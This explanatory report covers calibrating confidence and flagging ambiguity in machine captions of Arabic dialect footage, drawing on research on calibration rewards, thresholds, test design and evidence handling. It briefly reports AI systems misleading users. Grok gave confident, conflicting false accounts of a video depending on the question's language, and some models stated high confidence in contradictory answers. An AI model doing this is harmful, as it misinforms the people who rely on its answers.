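Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 questions whose answers require facts from two passages. They removed one passage from a third of the questions and both passages from another third, so the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. They also trained versions on maths problems.

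The table compares models rewarded only for right answers with models that also received the squared penalty. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Test | Accuracy, without → with penalty | Calibration error, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with missing evidence | Same kind of questions | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Questions with missing evidence | Six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
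| Maths | Maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |

The penalty made the model's confidence far more accurate while barely reducing the number of right answers. But on unfamiliar kinds of questions, confidence was still off by 21 to 25 percentage points on average. Street recordings would be similarly unfamiliar to a caption model trained on broadcasts.

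The models also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. A caption model with this flaw could give "four" 80% and "forty" 80%. Asking for the probabilities of all readings together and checking whether they add up to more than 100% would expose the problem.

Instructions alone did little to improve calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the model without the penalty to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped this analysis, and it wrote less than half as much text, which would help with live captions.

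A builder who can't retrain a commercial translation model could train a second model to judge its output. In the same study, such a judge had a calibration error of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones. It was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the unfamiliar questions, and it required running two large models.

Other researchers have found the training harder to get right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt with a similar reward on trivia questions. Over 437 training steps, the model's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised training on examples with suitable confidence figures reduced the calibration error to 0.03. The researchers had done little tuning of the reinforcement learning, so their result shows only that calibration was not easy to achieve.

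*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause. Reinforcement learning can reward only confidence figures that the model writes. If it writes 90% every time, right answers score 0.99 and wrong ones −0.81, so training favours the right answers. But none of the answers gives 55%, so the model never learns that 55% would have scored higher.

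*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) similarly finds that models state only a handful of different confidence values. Its solution is to read the number from a trainable part of the model instead of having the model write it as text. Training can then adjust the number directly, and the paper reports that accuracy and calibration improved together.

### How to train a model to give both readings

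As well as stating its confidence, a caption model has to write down the second reading, and models rarely do this unless someone asks.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

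The study used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and did not involve translation. Models may be worse at recognising ambiguity when they translate, given how poorly they identified ambiguous Chinese sentences in tests by Mo and colleagues.

Background passages made the models in Su and Cardie's study even less likely to ask for clarification. If captioning works the same way, giving a model news reports about an incident could make it more likely to choose one reading. A caption tool can't ask the speaker what she meant, so it needs to show both meanings.

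In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list the possible interpretations of a request, with an answer for each. In the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, so the model writes both interpretations and a database query for each.

For an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of valid answers that the model found. For a clear request, it is the share of the model's answers that are valid. In the clip about the teachers, "40" would score 0.5 and "[4 or 40]" would score 1. For the clearly audible "dawn", the caption "dawn" would score 1 and "[dawn or noon]" would score 0.5.

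The table gives results for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on questions about a text and on database queries.

| Method | Ambiguous requests with every valid answer found: text / databases | Share of answers to clear requests that were valid: text / databases |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 45.5% / 3.8% | 40.6% / 18.8% |
| Training on example answers | 20.3% / 58.8% | 70.6% / 74.7% |
| Training with the reward | 61.0% / 74.1% | 40.7% / 74.7% |

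The reward worked best for finding every valid answer. But when the model answered clear questions about a text, more than half of its answers were invalid, often because it added alternatives that the question did not allow. In captions, the same error would produce the over-hedged version of the clip, in which even "dawn" looked doubtful. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, too many interpretations are better than one wrong one, but that is much less clear for a viewer with three seconds to read a caption.

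The reward for ambiguous requests also doesn't penalise extra answers. A caption reading "[4, 14, 40 or 44]" would earn full marks, so a caption developer should deduct points for readings that the recording rules out.

The interpretations were mostly useful. In a check of 60 ambiguous examples, people judged that about nine in ten interpretations fitted the answers they accompanied. But sometimes the model wrote only "The question is ambiguous" and answered "Unknown". That is as uninformative as the notice that automatic translations may contain errors, and a developer should give it no credit.

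### Training data for captions

Saparina and Lapata needed only 741 ambiguous examples for questions about a text and 1,026 for databases, along with a larger number of clear ones. They trained with the reward using only the valid answers, without the written interpretations included in the database set. A developer can collect valid answers by keeping the different answers people give. Noisy speech may well need more examples, but a thousand doubtful clips is a realistic start for a group of newsrooms.

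None of these studies built such a collection for crisis footage. A developer could start by having several people who know the dialect transcribe and translate each clip independently, without seeing a machine version. If three of five hear "forty" and two hear "four", the dataset would record both readings and how many people heard each, rather than keeping only "forty" as a conventional dataset would.

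If the developer scores the model against each of the five listeners' answers, the average squared penalty for "forty" is smallest at 60% confidence. That figure is the share of listeners who answered "forty", which isn't the same as the chance that the man said it.

Someone also has to sort the listeners' disagreements. "Hit" and "struck" mean the same thing, so the model shouldn't learn to print both. If the listeners wrote the same Arabic words but translated them differently, the doubt is about what the words mean, and if they wrote different Arabic words, it is about the sound. Separate transcripts and translations let the developer teach the model to give the right reason for its doubt.

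A developer can create training clips with known answers by degrading clear recordings by known amounts. For example, she can take a recording of "forty teachers" and either add generator noise at several measured levels or cover the end of the number with the sound of a horn. These clips are the audio equivalent of Damani and colleagues' questions with missing passages.

If a horn added to a training clip makes the end of a number inaudible, the target caption has to change too. Keeping "40" as the target teaches the model to guess. Listeners who haven't heard the clear version should decide whether the number is still audible. The data also needs loud clips in which every word is clear, or the model may learn to express doubt whenever it hears a horn.

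Training clips without speech should include quiet rooms, wind, engines and gunfire, with targets such as "[gunfire, no speech]". Other clips should contain someone actually saying "thank you for watching", as in Zolkepli's training data for Whisper.

The scoring should count "[no speech]" as a right answer to a silent clip. If it's treated as a refusal and gets no credit, the model will again score better by inventing a sentence. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with 100% confidence or guess with confidence near zero. For captions, stating that nobody spoke is much safer than inventing a sentence and giving it a low confidence score that viewers may never see.

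Dialect labels should also allow more than one answer. A short shout may contain only words that people use in both Syria and Lebanon. If the speaker's birthplace is the only correct label, "Syrian or Lebanese" counts as wrong even though the recording supports nothing more precise. Labellers should list every dialect that fits, or choose "none of these". With Saparina and Lapata's reward, "Syrian or Lebanese" would then earn full marks and "Syrian" alone half.

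The finished dataset needs a sensible mix of clear and doubtful clips. Saparina and Lapata trained their model on three ambiguous examples for every clear one, because the clear ones would otherwise have dominated. A caption model trained on the same mix might label too many clear clips as doubtful, so its developer should test it on recordings where clear and doubtful speech occur in their natural proportions.

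### What researchers have tried on translation

The closest work on translation concerns gender. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) covers sentences in which a person, such as a judge, could be a man or a woman, but the target language requires a choice. Its system writes one translation with both forms wherever they differ, and links each pair to the person it describes. The links prevent mistakes such as a masculine article with a feminine noun. Captions could use the same format for "[4 or 40]", with a link to the doubtful sound.

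*VIDA* (2026) is a dataset of English image captions that are ambiguous without the picture. Two language models label each ambiguous term, and the dataset stores the type of ambiguity, an explanation and several possible translations. A video dataset could use similar records, but people would need to check the models' labels because models may miss rare meanings.

*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a translation system that follows fixed rules when something goes wrong. Its designers mention that a model could instead learn when to accept a translation, retry it or abstain, but they did not train or test such a model.

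| Technique | Tested on translation | Tested on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error reward (Damani and colleagues; Tan and colleagues) | No | Question answering and maths |
| Answering twice and abstaining if the answers disagree (Kalai and colleagues) | No | Factual questions |
| Training to list interpretations (Saparina and Lapata) | No | Questions about a text and database queries |
| Both gender forms in one translation (*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*) | Yes, written text | No |
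| Asking for confidence, without special training (Marashian and colleagues) | Yes, written text from English | No |

The "no" entries apply only to the named studies, and other researchers may have tried these methods on translation. Both translation studies used written text, so they did not have to deal with noise, silence or an unclear dialect.

### Written rules for a model's behaviour

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper describes OpenAI's position on uncertainty as ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain.

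What the model should do when it is 55% confident in "forty" depends on how much worse a wrong number is than a gap, and the ranking doesn't specify that. It also doesn't include captions that give both numbers.

A caption developer therefore needs more specific rules, such as "If two readings differ in a number, a name, a negation or who did what, print both. Do not identify anyone the speaker did not identify. If nobody speaks, say so." The developer should also score the model's captions against these rules during training, because instructions alone did little to improve calibration in Damani and colleagues' test.

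## How to set the warning threshold and test the system

Even if a model's confidence scores are accurate, the developer has to decide how much doubt justifies a mark on the screen. If the system marks every word with at least a 1% chance of being wrong, viewers will learn to ignore the marks. If the threshold is 50%, the "40" in the clip about the teachers will appear without a mark, because it has a 45% chance of being wrong. The threshold has to be somewhere in between, and the developer then has to check on recordings that the warnings appear where they should.

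### When a warning is worth its cost

Suppose a needless warning on a correct line costs *N*, in lost reading time and attention, and an error without a warning costs *M*. If the line has a chance *e* of being wrong, the average costs are:

cost of warning = (1 − *e*) × *N*

cost of not warning = *e* × *M*

Warning is cheaper when *e* × *M* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *N*, which means when

*e* > *N* ÷ (*N* + *M*)

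If a missed error is 20 times worse than a needless warning, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. A line at that threshold is right 20 times out of 21, so a newsroom that chooses this ratio accepts up to 20 needless warnings for each error caught. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the principle behind this rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

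A developer who tunes warnings for accuracy has also chosen a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of mistake, perhaps without noticing. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

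Errors differ in how much harm they do, so one threshold for all of them is too crude. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, had experts mark errors in translations to and from Arabic dialects, with 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. If a needless warning costs 1 point, those weights give these thresholds (the examples are invented):

| Severity | Weight | Warn above | Example |
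|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 50% | "a drone" for "the drone" |
| Major | 5 | 16.7% | "at noon" for "at dawn" |
| Critical | 25 | 3.8% | "go out" for "don't go out" |

To use such a table, the system has to compare its possible readings. If they differ only in whether they use "a" or "the", it doesn't need to warn at 30% doubt, but if one of them contains "don't", it should warn at 4%.

The weights are judgments, and experts don't fully agree on them. Two annotators who marked the same translations agreed only moderately on severity (0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Flores and colleagues recommend scoring a system over a plausible range of weights when nobody knows the exact ones. A newsroom might decide that a missed error is 10 to 50 times as bad as a needless warning, which puts the threshold between 9.1% and 2.0%. It might then prefer a system that does well across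 that range.

The rule also assumes that a warning prevents all the harm. If only half of viewers act on it, it prevents half as much, and the threshold at a ratio of 20 rises from 4.8% to 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. The rule further assumes that the tenth warning in a video does no more harm than the first, which is doubtful because some of the people who corrected underlined transcripts soon ignored the lines. Recognisers get at least a fifth of Syrian words wrong, so a 4.8% threshold for every word would mark most of the caption. The low thresholds should therefore apply only to errors that change what viewers would believe or do.

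An editor with one hour can check perhaps 30 lines. The system should rank the lines by expected harm (the chance of an error times the harm it would cause), so that she can work down from the top without needing a threshold.

The formula works only if the stated chances of error are right. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, Sheng and Ling tried a more practical method. They tested every possible threshold on labelled examples and kept the one whose errors did the least total harm. This clearly beat the formula on nine of their 12 datasets. The study dates from 2006 and its small datasets did not involve language, but the method is just as easy to use on captions. Its main requirement is a second set of clips for testing, because a threshold always looks good on the examples used to choose it.

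### Correcting confidence with a temperature

The alternative is to correct the probabilities first. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, the temperature *T*:

new probability of a reading = *p*^(1/*T*) ÷ the sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all readings

Suppose an overconfident recogniser gives "forty" 97% and "four" 3%. With a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square roots, 0.985 and 0.173, and divides each by their sum, which gives 85% and 15%. "Forty" still comes first, so the caption's wording stays the same. But the estimated chance of error has risen from 3% to 15%, above the 4.8% threshold, so the caption now needs a mark. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its first choice, and one below 1 raises it.

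To find the temperature, the developer runs the model on labelled clips it was not trained on and picks the value that gives the right readings the highest probability overall, which means the lowest average of −log *p* for the right reading. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which popularised the method, calls it the simplest and fastest of those it compared, and often the most effective. The method also works with a commercial service that returns only the probabilities of its alternatives, because the formula needs nothing else.

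In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) warn against calibrating on too few examples. If the model happens to get every example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which assigns 100% probability to the model's top answer every time. Calibrating on 50 clean news clips could therefore make a system more overconfident. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

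### Good calibration with little information

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, November 2026) shows how much a temperature can fix and what it cannot. Mariya tested two small open models, the general model Qwen and the Arabic-adapted Jais, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions from medical exams. She recorded the probability each model gave to each option, fitted a temperature on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

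| Model and language | Right answers | Average confidence before scaling | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 95% | 0.388 → 0.068 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 92% | 0.487 → 0.035 | 0.65 |
| Jais, English | 37% | 61% | 0.244 → 0.042 | 0.60 |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 62% | 0.308 → 0.042 | 0.58 |

Dividing the model's scores by a single temperature removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. It did not change the AUROC, the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one. Mariya ranked answers by the gap between the model's top two scores, and dividing every gap by the same temperature can't change their order.

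Jais in Arabic is the clearest case. After scaling, 98% of its answers fell into two groups, with average confidence of 27% and 33%. Those levels are honest, since Jais was right 31% of the time, but they give a user almost no help in deciding which answers to trust. When Mariya kept only the most confident fifth of answers, Jais's error rate in Arabic fell from 69% to 54%. The same filter cut Qwen's error rate in English from 44% to 10%.

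A threshold can't fix a system like this. A threshold of 4.8% would put a warning on every answer from Jais and from Qwen, whose most confident group of English answers averaged only 83% after scaling. A supplier who advertises a low calibration error should therefore also report the AUROC, as Mariya recommends.

Mariya also tested conformal prediction, which gives a list of answers instead of one. The developer chooses a target such as 90%, and the method uses labelled examples to make the lists just long enough that 90% of them contain the right answer. In all 24 settings, the share of lists containing the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target. But with a 90% target, the average list contained 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 89% for Jais in Arabic. In a caption, lists this long could turn "[4 or 40]" into "[4, 14, 40 or 44]".

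The target also holds only on average. Qwen's Arabic lists contained the right answer for 78% of surgery questions and up to 96% in other subjects. A caption system could likewise reach 90% overall while doing much worse on Yemeni Arabic.

These were exam questions, not translations, and no fluent Arabic reader checked them. The English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so the gap between the languages may come from the exams rather than the language. Still, both models needed a higher temperature on the Arabic set (10.9 against 8.7 for Qwen, 5.7 against 3.4 for Jais), so a temperature fitted on one kind of material may not suit another.

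### A competition to find errors in dialect translations

The error detection task in the AlexandriaX 2026 competition is the closest thing to a public test of warnings for Arabic dialects. *The First Shared Task on Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation* (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition. Competitors received English sentences with machine translations into Egyptian, Emirati, Mauritanian, Moroccan or Palestinian Arabic. Their programs had to mark each wrong passage and assign it to one of six categories, such as meaning, grammar or wrong language variety.

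The best F1 for overlap with the experts' marks on the 145 test sentences was 0.54. The winning program scored 0.63 on Egyptian but only 0.38 on Mauritanian, so its average doesn't show how well it works on either dialect. For comparison, two experts marking the same translations in the study by Magdy and colleagues reached 0.76 on a similar measure.

*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning program, which combines GPT-5.5 with a small Arabic model. In a trial on practice data, a version of the program missed 772 of 2,240 errors, or 34%. Of its 3,241 flags, 1,773 matched no error. When a flag matched an error, the category was right three times out of four, so finding errors was harder than categorizing them.

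They also tried a dummy system with no model, which marked every translation as wrong from start to finish and always chose the most common category. It scored 0.37 on the 138 development sentences, better than the 0.26 scored by the organisers' trained baseline. A competitor, REGLAT, marked such long spans that its overlap F1 was 0.43 while its exact-match score was 0.004. Anyone who tests caption warnings should also run two dummies, one that warns on every line and one that never warns, and reject any scoring rule under which either does well.

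AlexandriaX tests translation into dialect, but captions for foreign viewers are translated out of dialect, which produces different errors. Magdy and colleagues found that wrong meanings made up 68% to 92% of the errors in translations from dialects into English. In translations into dialect, the biggest problem was usually the wrong variety of Arabic, an error that English output can't contain. For Mauritanian, 82% of errors concerned dialect or register, and most of those were the wrong variety. A program may therefore do well in the competition by recognising formal Arabic, yet be of little help with an English caption that mistranslates a warning as an invitation.

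### What the test set should contain

A builder will probably have to make her own test set, since none of the sets described so far combines dialect speech, measured noise and English captions. It needs these parts:

| Part | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect and noise | One Yemeni sentence, clean and with a generator at three measured volumes | More marks as expert listeners lose more words |
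| No speech | Wind, engines, gunfire | "[no speech]" |
| Ambiguous line | A horn covers the end of the number | "[4 or 40]" |
| Its clear partner | The same horn sounds just after the number | "40", unmarked |
| Two sides | The same audio, described as coming from either side | The same caption and marks |
| Two languages | The same clip, captioned in English and in French | The same facts and marks |

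The pairs of ambiguous and clear lines can reveal a fault that accuracy alone doesn't show. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) used sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", along with versions that replaced "she" with "he" or "they". Spanish, French, Russian and Ukrainian require a gender for the mechanic, but "they" doesn't indicate one. A good model's translations should therefore vary more for "they" than for "he" or "she". The researchers sampled 128 translations of each sentence and measured how much they varied. The table gives their results for OPUS-MT, a family of free translation models.

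| Into | Translation quality (out of 100) | Variation, clear sentences | Variation, ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.9 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| French | 83.6 | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| Russian | 79.4 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Ukrainian | 70.8 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

The two models with the best translations were less uncertain about the ambiguous sentences than about the clear ones, when they should have been more uncertain. For the mechanic referred to as "they", all four models produced only masculine forms. The models are old and small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for newer ones, but the test is easy to reuse. Given a pair of lines, one ambiguous and one clear, a caption system should pass only if it marks the ambiguous line and leaves the clear one unmarked. A system that marks every line or no lines therefore fails every pair.

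Each line also needs several expert translations. The AlexandriaX organisers name this as a priority for future editions, because scoring against a single reference penalises valid wording. In development tests of one translation model, Alamr and colleagues found that 39% of the words in the reference translations corresponded to a different word in the model's output, and string matching couldn't separate synonyms from mistakes. For captions, the experts only need to agree on the facts, such as the number, the names, any "not", and who did what to whom.

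Each dialect needs its own results, which takes more clips than builders tend to expect. The AlexandriaX test had about 29 sentences per dialect. Alamr and colleagues report that improvements they had chosen on slices of about 27 sentences often reversed on other data. If a system catches 80% of 25 errors, the uncertainty is about 16 percentage points either way, and with 100 errors it is still about 8. In a dialect where a fifth of lines contain a serious error, finding 100 errors takes 500 lines. A newsroom that can't check that many lines for every dialect should test fewer dialects properly and say which ones it left out.

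The test clips should also come from different speakers and events than the clips used to train the system, fit the temperature and set the threshold. Otherwise the system may pass because the same voice or village name appeared in those clips.

### What to score

The main result is the number of serious errors without a warning, with the number of needless warnings beside it. The same ratio that set the threshold combines them into one cost:

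cost = (missed errors × 20) + needless warnings

On 100 lines with 10 serious errors, a system that never warns gets a total penalty of 200, and one that always warns gets 90. A useful system must score below 90.

Ordinary translation scores can't replace this count. Magdy and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between their experts' severity scores and a standard automatic score based on overlap with a reference translation. Their own score starts at 100 and subtracts the severity points as a percentage of the word count. For the 13 words from the balcony, one minor error lowers the score to 92, and one critical error, such as the lost "don't", lowers it to zero.

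A caught error should earn full marks only if the system also gives the right reason, since editors use the reason to find the right kind of help. The tester can check the reason against the part of the test set the clip came from, because she knows, for example, which clips she added a horn to. She should report results separately for each reason, because good results on a common reason can hide poor results on a rare one. In AlexandriaX, about 58% of the marked errors in the training data belonged to a single category, so the dummy did well by always choosing it.

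The last measure is what readers conclude from the translation. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) translated 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation. If "her career" became "his career" halfway through, one architect appeared to be two people. The models EuroLLM and Gemma had almost the same quality score for Romanian (85.6 and 85.4), but readers counted correctly in 78% of EuroLLM's translations and 88% of Gemma's. The researchers cite news reports of asylum applications that failed because a translation turned "I" into "we". The same error in translated footage of a strike would change the reported number of victims.

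They also had language models play a strategy game in which translated messages passed between two groups of players. In 46 cases, the translation turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more of these errors tended to have more failed orders and more conflicts (correlations of 0.32 and 0.34), but the quality score barely correlated with the errors (0.08).

To test caption warnings in this way, a builder can show people the clips and ask questions with known answers, such as "Does she tell them to go out?" and "How many teachers did they take?", with "The caption doesn't settle it" as an option. Participants should also say whether they would share the clip, hold it or ask a speaker of the dialect, much as Ki and colleagues asked about sharing translations. Half of the participants should see the captions without the marks, so that the builder can tell whether the marks made a difference.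 The participants have to be human, because when Mohammed and colleagues first tried language models for the counting, the models' answers changed with the wording of the question.

### Testing for even-handedness

A system can be accurate on average and still treat two sides of a war differently. A model might choose "rioter" over "protester" because of how its instructions describe the event, and it might also mark one side's words as uncertain more often. To check for this, the tester submits the same recording twice, described once as "statement by an army officer" and once as "statement by a rebel commander", and compares the words, the marks and the gaps. None of the studies above ran this test on captions. The method comes from Staliūnaitė and colleagues, whose sentences differed only in a pronoun, so any change in the result had to come from the pronoun.

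Some captions will change by chance, so the direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose 30 of 200 recordings lose a warning under one description and keep it under the other. If 15 of the changes favour the army and 15 the rebels, the system is erratic but not biased. If 25 favour the army, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one in 3,000 such tests.

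A second version of the test changes the attacker named in the sentence. Actors record "The army shelled the school" and "The rebels shelled the school" in the same voice and with the same noise. Both captions should name the attacker and have the same marks. Captions should also treat disputed place names equally, following each side's name with the other side's in brackets, whoever is speaking.

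A correction for bias can overshoot, so the tester has to repeat the test after every fix. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied a published correction to the Ukrainian model, all 128 translations made the mechanic a woman when the sentence used "she", up from 72. But the corrected model also made the mechanic a woman when the sentence used "they", which doesn't indicate gender.

The two-language test checks whether answers depend on who is asking. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* describes a video, probably AI-generated, that spread during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The video showed missiles falling in a uniform pattern, with no sound on impact. When asked in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date. When asked in Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked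 it to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, and each reached a different audience. Alex Mahadevan, a media literacy specialist, told ASL19 that Grok's guess about an image depends partly on the wording of the question.

A bilingual checker can test captions by comparing the English and French versions of the same clip. If the English has "[4 or 40]" and the French has only "40", the system has failed even if the man did say forty, because French readers weren't told about the doubt. Both versions can agree and still be wrong, so this test only adds to the comparison with the experts' translations. The clips must be the same in both languages, because a gap between the languages proves little if the clips differ, as the exam questions did in Mariya's study.

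### Two invented systems compared

In this example, a newsroom tests two systems on 1,000 lines of speech, 100 pairs of ambiguous and clear lines, and 100 clips without speech. All the numbers are invented.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines without a serious error | 900 (90%) | 870 (87%) |
| Serious errors without a warning | 70 of 100 | 27 of 130 |
| … in Standard Arabic (500 lines) | 4 of 10 | 5 of 20 |
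| … in Levantine (300 lines) | 18 of 30 | 9 of 45 |
| … in Yemeni (200 lines) | 48 of 60 | 13 of 65 |
| Needless warnings | 50 | 130 |
| Caught errors with the right reason | 15 of 30 | 82 of 103 |
| Pairs with a mark on the ambiguous line only | 31 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Silent clips with invented speech | 22 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Right decisions by readers | 74% | 83% |
| Cost, with a missed error 20 times worse | 1,450 | 670 |

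System A translates more accurately than System B overall and in every dialect, but it leaves 70 serious errors unmarked. Of those, 48 are in Yemeni, which makes up only a fifth of the test. System A's penalty is (70 × 20) + 50 = 1,450. This is worse than if it had put a warning on every line, which would give a penalty of 900, one point for each correct line. System B's penalty is 670, which is better than the 870 it would get by warning on every line.

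The result doesn't depend much on counting a missed error as 20 times as bad as a needless warning. System A does less harm overall only if a missed error is less than about twice as bad, and few people would say that of a caption that reverses the meaning of a warning in the footage.

The comparison depends far more on whether readers act on the warnings. If a warning prevents only half the harm, each caught error still adds 10 to a system's total, and the totals become 1,750 for System A and 1,700 for System B. System B makes more mistakes and needs readers to heed its warnings to limit the harm, so its lead nearly disappears when they ignore half of them.

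System A's maker could also lower the system's warning threshold before the newsroom decides. That would help if the system's confidence scores distinguish the 70 missed errors from the correct lines. If the system must mark almost every line to catch them, its cost will be near 900, still well above System B's. Either way, the newsroom needs new clips for the second test, because the maker will have tuned the threshold to the old ones.

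## How to keep doubt attached to a translation used as evidence

A newsroom can choose the better of two caption systems and still mislead a court, because the caption's marks of uncertainty can be lost when people reuse it. Suppose an archive receives the clip in which a man says that they came at dawn and took the "[4 or 40]" teachers. A researcher finds it through a search, an analyst sums it up in one line, and a lawyer copies that line into a chart for the judge. The brackets can be dropped at any step without anyone acting in bad faith.

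### Finding a clip and proving what it shows

A false match in a search takes a researcher a minute to dismiss, but a clip that the search misses may never be found. The search index should therefore include every plausible reading, so that the clip comes up for both "4 teachers" and "40 teachers". When a translation is used as evidence, a wrong reading can help convict someone, so nobody should rely on the machine translation until a person has checked it against the audio.

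The Bangladesh Protest Archive has used software for the first purpose. Two organisations, WITNESS and Activate Rights, created the archive after the uprising of July 2024, and it now holds more than 10,000 images and videos. In September 2026, Eron and colleagues described how researchers preparing an investigation of the violence in Uttara, a district of Dhaka, searched the archive with VSIN, a platform that one of the three authors created.

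VSIN groups copies of the same video, transcribes speech in several languages, matches faces and voices across clips and marks possible weapons. Language models such as Google's Gemini describe each 30-second clip, and researchers can search the descriptions for phrases such as "train tracks" or "pink shirt". They can also ask questions in sequence, first whether people in uniform appear and, if so, whether those people use weapons.

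A chain of questions can hide doubt. If the model is almost undecided about the first question but answers "no", it never reaches the later questions, and the results don't show how close the decision was. A builder can prevent this by allowing the answer "unsure" and asking the later questions about those clips too.

VSIN also suggests where a video was filmed, and Eron and colleagues describe two of its mistakes. The model placed one video at a college because of a sign that only marked the start of the road there. It placed another image in Fulbaria because of a Fulbaria Traffic Zone police box, but the box was in Chankharpul, which belongs to the same zone. In both cases the model recognised the clue but lacked the local information to interpret it. A translation program has the same problem when the transcript of *zenana* is correct but the program can't interpret the slang.

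The instructions given to a model can also slant its descriptions. The three authors illustrate how a "protester" can become a "rioter" with two prompts for the same footage. One tells the model to act as a human rights researcher documenting the student uprising and describe what it sees and hears without judgment. The other tells it to act as an analyst of "threats to public order" and focus on illegal activity and property damage. They don't report how often a prompt changes a label in practice.

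In the Uttara investigation, researchers limited the software to details that people can see or hear, such as signs, weapons, gunshots and smoke, and verified every finding themselves. A model may recognise that a man appears to be in handcuffs, but it can't reliably determine whether his arrest was unlawful.

Eron and colleagues suggest that a transcription error may be relatively easy to identify and correct, while a wrong location or identification could change the course of an investigation. Transcription errors are relatively easy to catch when they garble the text, but not when a fluent transcript has lost the word "don't".

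They leave open whether researchers should see footage before the model's description of it, and whether the software should hide the description until someone asks for it. They point out that even a clearly labelled description draws attention to some details and away from others. They also ask how to communicate uncertainty, since a model's rating of its own certainty is unreliable. For speech, the priming experiments are a good reason to hide the text at first, but those experiments didn't test written descriptions of pictures.

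### What the Berkeley Protocol covers

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* as a guide for people who investigate abuses with material from the internet. OHCHR released an advance version in 2020 and published the final edition in all six official UN languages in 2022.

Much of the advice in the 2020 text applies well to translations. Investigators should preserve an unaltered original, work on copies and document every change. They should search in all relevant languages and scripts, and consider slang when deciding which languages matter. Their reports should identify any gaps or uncertainties that might affect the findings.

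OHCHR's guidance contains very little about translation itself. OHCHR lists translation as a type of data processing, alongside merging data sets and changing file formats, and says it may be necessary when investigators or their software can't read a language. OHCHR also says investigators should document this processing and be aware of possible bias if they use language software. But the chapters on investigating and reporting do not specify who should translate, whether a second person should check the result or how to mark a word with two readings.

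OHCHR is much stricter about identifying people by their faces or the way they walk, which it reserves for forensic experts. Its examples of specialist skills a team might need are digital forensics, satellite imagery analysis and data science, but not languages. An investigator could follow all of this advice and still report that the man said "40 teachers".

Some of the omission is deliberate, because the protocol was meant to set out principles that would outlast particular tools. The protocol also drew on working groups from the Office of the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, but it does not state the prosecutors' own policy on machine transcription or translation.

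### Keeping the file and hearing it first

The first step is to keep the original file. For web pages that may become evidence in court, OHCHR sets a minimum of the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page. It also recommends a hash value, which is a string of characters calculated from a file. The string changes if anyone alters the file.

A matching hash shows that the file is the same one the investigator collected, but not that its contents are true. OHCHR notes that when a person makes statements in a video, investigators have to authenticate the video and verify the statements separately. If the statements are in a language the court doesn't know, investigators also have to show that the translation matches what the person said.

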